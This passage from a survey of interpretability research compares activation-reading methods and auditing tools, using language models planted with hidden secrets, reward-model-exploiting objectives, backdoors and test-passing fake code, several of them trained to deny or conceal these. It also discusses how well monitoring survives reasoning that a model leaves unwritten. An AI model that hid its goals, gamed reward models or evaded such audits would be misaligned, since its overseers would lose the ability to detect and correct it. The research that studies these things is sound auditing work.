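The target model beat Qwen and the much larger Llama, which suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining its own activations. The target also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score on new SAE features with 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen reached 35%.

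However, two close relatives did about as well as the target on SAE features, and the predecessor also matched it on whole activations. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The last two rows support this. The 70B model has longer activations, so the target's activations must be translated into its own. When the researchers trained this translation in advance to match the two models' activations on the same text, the 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. They didn't do this for Qwen, so poor translation may also explain part of its deficit.

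Belinda Li and colleagues recognize that similarity predicts performance but still call the result privileged access. The term is reasonable if it means only that some models can read certain activations better than others can, but it would be misleading if it suggested that a model monitors itself.

The advantage also appeared in two tasks with Qwen3-8B as the target. Qwen predicted the exact effect of patching its own activations in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for Llama. It predicted the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question in 83% of cases, compared with 58% for Llama. Translation can't explain the second gap, because that task involves no inserted activations. But Qwen may simply work out what it would answer without the hint, as the previous section noted for a similar experiment.

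An NLA can keep working after its target model changes a little. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of secret-word models and had the NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of these models.

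### Adapters for a frozen model

A verbalizer may not need much training at all. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which alters a vector before it enters the model. The simplest version multiplies the vector *v* by one number *a* and adds a fixed vector *b*:

v′ = a × v + b

The adapter has 4,097 adjustable numbers for activations with 4,096 entries. With the adapter, a 70-billion-parameter model produced labels for SAE features that scored 71% on a test of how well text written from a label activates the feature, compared with 63% for the labels used to train the adapter. On another task, the top-ranked topic was correct 94% of the time with the adapter and 1% without it. Adapters with more adjustable numbers generalized less well.

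The fixed vector *b* alone accounted for 85% of the improvement. Since *b* is the same for every input, it carries no information about the particular concept. It probably works like a better prompt, putting the model in a state where it can describe the vector it receives. This suggests that language models can already describe many of their own concept vectors, and that Patchscopes and SelfIE often failed because they presented the vectors badly.

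An adapter has so few adjustable numbers that it can hardly store facts from its training. But the frozen model has all of its own knowledge and could still guess Maria Silva's country from her name.

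## Describing concepts for which people have no word

A labeler that receives twenty passages always writes a phrase, and an activation verbalizer always writes a description, even if the network uses a distinction that no English phrase captures. In that case, both probably name the nearest familiar idea. A low score for the label would be a warning sign of this, but it could also mean that the labeler did poor work or that the feature responds to several unrelated things.

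Lacking a single word for a concept is a minor problem. Before anybody coined "doomscrolling", people could describe the habit as compulsively reading bad news on a phone. A distinction is harder to deal with when its shortest accurate description is too long for anyone to use. Every direction is completely described by its list of weights, but thousands of numbers don't help a person recognize new cases.

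### Alien content

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever argue that the outputs of an AI system could have meanings that no human language expresses. In their example, lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data and crime reports, and identifies a crucial factor common to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. But it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", and people would struggle to work out what kind of thing to look for. Even an output in plain English, such as "Lucie is high risk", might express a category of the system's own.

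What gives a system's outputs their meaning, the subject of metasemantics, could be unfamiliar too. On one account, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the meaning of GPT-3's sentences might instead depend on how the archive behind its training data extracted text from websites. They don't think just any fact could play this role, since nobody would believe that the quartz crystals in a pet rock make it mean that it's snowing. Their test is whether the proposed facts would give the outputs contents that serve the purposes of content, such as helping us assess what a system does.

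A follower of Quine or Donald Davidson might object that we can always translate a system's concepts into our own words. Quine and Davidson work out what speakers mean from their behavior, assuming the speakers are mostly rational. Cappelen and Dever reply that an AI system may have no beliefs or desires for this method to work with. They add that we might see a system sort objects intelligently and still have no category that matches its own. This second point is more relevant to features inside a network, since researchers can measure how a feature sorts inputs without assuming that the network believes anything.

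In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund accepts that such categories are possible but denies that they make a language alien in structure. "Grue" is a strange predicate, but it still applies to some things and not to others. Eklund adds that strange-looking outputs may be ordinary sentences in an odd notation, and that we may credit AI systems with contents only because doing so is convenient. By this standard, an unlabeled direction in a network is strange rather than alien. It gives a reading for every input, so researchers can show people the cases where the reading is high, even if nobody can summarize them.

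Where translation fails, Cappelen and Dever see two other ways to communicate. Bridging pairs the alien content with a human one that is similar, overlaps with it or plays a corresponding role. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", but a listener who treats one as the other can still communicate well enough. In integration, we acquire the content by adding a word for it to our language. If we define "gloobish" as whatever the system detects when its red light flashes, we gain a word but no understanding of when it applies. They want "gloobish" to mean the property itself, but acknowledge that it is unclear what relation to the system would give it that meaning. They mention learning the category from examples as one possibility.

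### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these outputs to compare possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for directions that could explain AlphaZero's plans and taught some of them to people through examples:

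1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were more likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. They compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation AlphaZero chose with the activations z⁻ along continuations it rejected. They then looked for the direction v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. (A list of zeros would satisfy this, so the computation also needs a minimum gap.) If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.
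3. They kept a direction only if it was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that fit the direction. It trained on some of those positions and took a test on others, and the researchers compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.
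4. They kept a direction only if it was novel. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. A direction passed if the main patterns in the first set of activations always reconstructed it better than those in the second. This removed another 27.1%.

The filters are essential because, in a layer with 16,384 numbers, many directions will fit one plan by accident. However, passing the novelty filter doesn't prove that an idea is new. A direction could also pass because strong players know the idea but rarely reach positions that call for it.

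The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the study reported in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those positions and tried new positions for the same concepts. They never received a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

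| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small if the concepts are independent, because whole-number changes that fit these counts would give at least about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice 0.32, but a cruder test that considers only whether each concept improved or got worse gives weaker evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would improve 5.5% of the time.

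A more serious weakness is that the study had no control condition for the grandmasters, although it had one for the student network. After studying a dozen surprising moves, a player may look harder for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players look for such moves anyway, and call the study a proof of concept. A larger study could test for this effect by giving players new puzzles on both concepts they had studied and concepts they had not.

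The concepts remain hard to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, this weakness lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare to push a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

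Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's pieces and restrict the opponent's. They warn that this description may be incomplete and concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. As a form of bridging, they also built a graph that links the new direction to those for known concepts, such as controlling space. They think any verbal description will resemble existing concepts because words are tied to existing ideas. The evidence that the puzzles belong together is therefore that one direction fits them all and that practice on some helps with others.

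### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a word to a language model's vocabulary and then asked the model what the word meant. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and trained only the new word's embedding (the list of numbers that stands for it).

Each training example contained a question, a request for an answer of the new kind ("Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap), a reply that showed the concept and an ordinary reply. Training made the first reply more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary reply. Each new word had 2,100 examples, based on 700 questions.

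The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word and put it through a twelve-question survey about the word's meaning. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the survey answers into one instruction. To check a synonym or an instruction, they used it in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma's replies changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap that it closes:

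(result with the description − ordinary result) / (result in the training replies − ordinary result)

For example, Gemma's ordinary replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training replies for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. When the researchers used the synonym "statement" and asked for "a statement answer", the replies averaged 7.0 sentences. The score is (7.0 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 86%.

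| Concept in the training replies | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms look wrong to people but work on models. Hewitt and colleagues call them "machine-only synonyms". In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt notes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language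 Models* that both "lack" and the new word produce this terse tone, but an explicit request for a single sentence doesn't.

The effect of "lack" is real, but Gemma's explanation for suggesting it was a confabulation. Gemma generated an etymology in which the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed "no", "lack" and "absence". An odd word alone isn't enough to shorten the replies, since "record", another of Gemma's suggestions, left them at 42.8 sentences. Testing a set of randomly chosen words would show how unusual "lack" is.

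Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the word's starting embedding. The word for short replies started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". A researcher could separate what a word has learned from what it started with by training it from several starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

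A description can also get a high plug-in score without describing the intended concept. The training replies for "wrong answers" were supposed to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect. The long description instead described single random words, random strings of characters and incomplete sentences. It scored 127% because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. Checking a second property, such as whether the replies were complete sentences, would have distinguished the gibberish from the intended replies.

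It is also unclear how much of a description comes from Gemma's account of the word. While answering the survey about the "like" word, Gemma used "like" more often, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini described this habit instead of what Gemma wrote about the word's meaning. A person who read the training replies might have produced an equally good description.

All seven concepts already had simple English descriptions, which the researchers used to generate the training replies. They came closer to an unnamed concept when they trained a word for replies to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference reply. People can state this definition but can't judge replies by it. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's replies met the standard, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Hewitt and colleagues do not report Gemma describing this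 word, and Hewitt acknowledges that nobody has worked out when models can describe what they learn in this way. A researcher could extend the method to an unlabeled feature by training a word on texts where the feature is strong, but would still need to check the word against the feature, because it might capture something else that the texts share.

### Do human chess concepts disappear in deeper layers?

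In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the center and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight). The probes' accuracy reached 85% in early layers but fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

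However, the same pattern would appear if the probes failed. Two of the three types of probe read only the last token, so they would miss a concept that the network stored elsewhere. The third type reads every token. With suitable settings, it could ignore all but the last and give the same answers as the logistic probe, yet it scored 12 to 17 points lower on ordinary chess positions. This gap must come from how well the researchers could fit the probes, and it is close to the lower end of the 15–30 point decline across layers. Fitting was difficult because the test suite has only 100 positions per concept, while even the simplest probe has 1,024 weights. Lomasov and colleagues report no control with random labels or an untrained network.

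High probe accuracy in the early layers is also weak evidence that the network shares human concepts, because these layers are close to the encoded board, and anyone could work out the concept from the board. A probe trained directly on the board would show how much the early layers add.

The researchers also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. They say accuracy fell by 10–20% and take this as evidence of memorized patterns. Their results table shows drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. A probe trained on ordinary positions may do worse on unusual ones even if the network represents the concept equally well in both.

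AlphaZero shows that strong play does not always drive out human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could accurately predict many human concepts from the trained network's activations. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues tested directions for concepts from the same suite in four layers near AlphaZero's output. The readings were in the expected order in 90–92% of test cases, even in a layer with only 64 numbers. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the transformer's accuracy because the networks and measures differ.

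Even if the decline in the transformer is real, the last layers may discard information that is no longer useful for choosing a move. The absence of a human concept is therefore not evidence that an alien one has replaced it. To show that, researchers would need to find a direction that affects the network's moves, applies to new positions and is not a combination of known concepts. They would also need to try other human vocabularies first, as the case of "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT showed.

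## Comparing the methods on models whose hidden content is known

When researchers plant a fact or habit in a model, they know the correct answer and can check other people's findings against it. They usually train the model to deny what was planted, then ask a person or an AI agent who doesn't know the answer to find it. Repeating the search with different tools shows which tools make a correct answer more likely.

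### What the answer key contains

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first is a secret-word model, like those in the tests of activation oracles. The second follows an instruction hidden in its prompt as base64 text, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal the instruction. The third answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

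An audit means little if the model never learned the hidden information, so the researchers first checked that it had. They asked the gender models questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender and could not be guessed from the wording. These models did about as well as an ordinary model given the user's gender in its prompt.

Some planted habits fail such a check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench (discussed below), and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its habit on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the habit more often than the unmodified model, with the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

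The answer key also lists what the researchers tried to teach, which may not be the rule the network learned. One AuditBench model was trained on examples to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The same examples might teach a model to praise anyone who works at an AI company. An auditor who reported that broader rule could describe the network correctly and still lose marks. In one successful audit, the agent told the two rules apart by comparing the model's replies to users from different AI companies.

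### Getting a model to write its secret

Cywiński and colleagues gave each method's output to a small language model, the auditor, which then guessed the secret. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word and five at the instruction. For the gender, it chose between two options, so it would be right half the time by chance.

The best results came from prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. A related method has the model write the user's next message, because it may have learned secrecy only for its role as the assistant. Methods that read the activations, including the logit lens and SAEs, also helped the auditor in all three settings, but less than prefilling did.

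The strongest SAE features are often active on almost any text. To find informative ones, the researchers ranked features by

score = (average strength on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / how often the feature is active in general)

A feature with an average strength of 5 that is active half the time scores 5 × log 2, or about 3.5. One with an average strength of 2 that is active 1% of the time scores 2 × log 100, or about 9.2, so it ranks higher.

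Even a model with no secret will write something when prefilled with "My secret is:". This weakness matters more outside such tests, where investigators have no answer key. They should therefore give the same opening to the original model and look for answers that only the modified model gives.

### The model that exploits reward-model biases

Developers often train language models using scores from a reward model, a network that estimates how much people would like an answer. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in these scores. They first gave it documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from the harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, to the dangerous, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and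 to conceal why. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target and an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew about these preferences as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list odd habits.

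| Training data the agent could search | Adding a natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable help |
| The early documents only | No benefit, because search already worked well | No reliable help |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable help |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and ran the NLA on the response. The NLA described the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model biases in general.

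The comparison favors the NLA in one respect. The researchers trained both tools on generic text that didn't mention the Oxford study, but the NLA, unlike the SAE, started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the study. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents did succeed with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents. Starting from the audited model is legitimate, since an auditor can do the same with any model whose weights are available. But it leaves open whether the NLA got the idea from the activation or from what it had already learned. Researchers could test this by running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that has just written a chocolate recipe. If the descriptions still mention reward-model biases, those mentions come from the NLA.

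The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause.

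Searching the training data worked well compared with the other methods. Agents that could search only the early documents looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. They did better than agents that could search all the data, which assumed that the problem came from later training and searched mostly there. Searching worked because the planted documents state the cause outright. The cause of an unplanned habit may be spread over many examples, none of which describes it.

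### Fourteen habits in 56 models

Testing a tool on a single planted objective can't show how well it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 habits in Llama 3.3 70B, such as favoring Russia's geopolitical interests or becoming much more peppy as a conversation continues. They taught each habit through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either good examples alone or a stricter method that also penalized confessions. Combining the two ways of teaching with the two ways of discouraging confession gave four models for each habit, or 56 in total.

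An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model, usually with one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted habit. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or continuing plain text, with prompts from the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
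| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each percentage covers 896 runs but only 14 habits. If a tool made agents always find one habit they had never found before, the percentage would rise by 7 points. Differences of a point or two are therefore not worth interpreting, but the gain from the helper model is large.

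Tools that read or change activations helped most on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, or about one extra habit. With the stricter training, they lowered success by 3 to 4 points. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

Part of this deficit may come from how the tools were set up. The SAEs, the logit lens and the activation oracles used activations from 50 generic prompts. Those prompts may never have triggered a habit that appears only when the user is an Anthropic researcher, and none of the activation-based tools helped to find it. The helper model produced varied prompts and accepted hints from the agent. When it had the target write the user's turn, the target's output included fictional users from Anthropic, and agents found the habit in 15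 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

SAEs did help in one case, a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. Agents found this skepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 of 16 with SAEs, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The model was among the 12 that the researchers used while developing their tools, so these figures may be optimistic.

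An agent can also fail to use the right clue when a tool provides it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely passed the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents that read Petri's accurate descriptions of escalating enthusiasm mistook it for sycophancy. Steering towards honesty misled agents because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it. Their agent was a fairly small model, and they expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

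### Named concepts in ordinary models

Researchers can compare methods on ordinary models when someone can already name the concept and label examples of it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model towards them. Simple directions such as the difference of means were best at detection. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

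*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested probes in conditions that should favor SAEs: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. A probe on SAE features could plausibly do better in these conditions because it chooses among units that already resemble concepts. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

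*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives a similar example. In Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognized when it was being tested, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. None of these comparisons measures how well SAEs suggest concepts that nobody has named.

### Are planted concepts easier to find?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes a small and fairly readable part of its representations. Minder and colleagues found that comparing activations before and after such training can reveal its subject. A concept learned gradually from varied text may not leave such a concentrated trace. Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples when they trained their secret-word and gender models, to try to make the trace less concentrated.

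AuditBench plants the same 14 habits in every group of models, so it shows how much the method of planting matters. Average success across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the habits from documents and had milder training against confession, but 22.2% for models that learned them from conversations and had stricter training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Having the model continue plain text worked especially well on models trained on documents, probably because the test resembled their training.

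Planted concepts can be harder to find in other respects. The AuditBench models were trained to conceal theirs, and before that training they often disclosed them when asked. Most unplanned habits haven't been through such training. The success rates therefore can't be used as estimates for natural concepts, since they could be too high or too low. Rankings of tools are a little more useful, but only if they hold across several kinds of training.

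An auditor who also has an earlier version of the model can look for what changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models with planted behaviors, including backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behavior), and this helped an auditor find the behaviors. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model's failure to produce a fact is poor evidence that the fact is gone.

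### When two methods disagree

In the reward-model audit, the SAE pointed to chocolate in recipes and the NLA pointed to known reward-model biases. The first description suggests that the model might have 47 separate habits. The second suggests that it might have one aim, pleasing reward models, and consult a remembered list of their biases. The following tests could show which account is right.

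The missing SAE feature is weak evidence for separate habits, because an SAE trained on generic text had little chance to learn a feature for an invented study. The NLA's description is better evidence for a single aim, but only if it passes the check with activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. High confidence wouldn't settle the question. Torrielli and colleagues point out that activation oracles can give confident wrong answers even when their scores are well calibrated.

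Next, the investigator needs cases where the accounts predict different behavior. The invented study listed 52 preferences, but the model was trained to act on only 47 of them. A model that aims to please reward models has a reason to act on the other five, while a model with separate habits has no particular reason to. The investigator should also compare the trained model with one that has read the documents but had none of the later training, because reading about the preferences might be enough to make a model act on them.

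An intervention would be more decisive. The investigator builds a direction for reward-model bias at the middle layer, removes it, and counts how often each habit appears. If a single aim drives the habits, many of them should become rarer, including adding chocolate to recipes and omitting advice to see a doctor. Removing the SAE's chocolate feature should affect only recipes, and removing random directions should have little effect. If removing the chocolate feature changes the model's behavior but removing the general direction doesn't, the model may contain information about the biases without using it when it acts. If removing either one changes behavior, the NLA has described a common cause and the SAE one of its effects.

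### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Access | What to try first | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases does the model count as an insult? | Text only | Cases on which rival definitions disagree | People's verdicts on the same cases |
| Does the model have a hidden habit? | Text, including control over how its answers begin | Conversation, then many varied prefills | The same prompts on an unmodified model |
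| What did fine-tuning change? | Weights before and after | Differences in neurons or activations | New prompts that should show the change |
| Is a named concept present in this text? | Activations and labeled examples | A prompted model and a linear probe | Examples that separate it from related concepts |
| Where did a strange habit come from? | Training data | Search, including the earliest training stage | Retraining without the suspected data |
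| What is behind a habit, if the data are unavailable? | Activations | An NLA, at several layers | Interventions and a second method |
| Does the model use the concept? | Power to change activations | Removal and steering | Random directions and unrelated tasks |

Auditors outside a company usually have only the text, so the last rows of the table are mostly available to developers and to researchers who study open models. In an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, text alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

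Developers are also changing what they want from interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a move from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on practical problems where progress can be measured. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and to trace the causes of unwanted behavior.

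One reason is that a model's text may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This limits how far AuditBench's results apply to current models. Its text-based tools worked best on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, and may lose some of that advantage on models that do more of their reasoning internally.

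Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in pre-release audits to check whether a model recognizes tests without saying so. Anthropic is also developing the J-lens further. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version called the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each. It then combines these averages using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Testing it on the AuditBench models would show whether it also helps auditors find things they haven't been told to look for.
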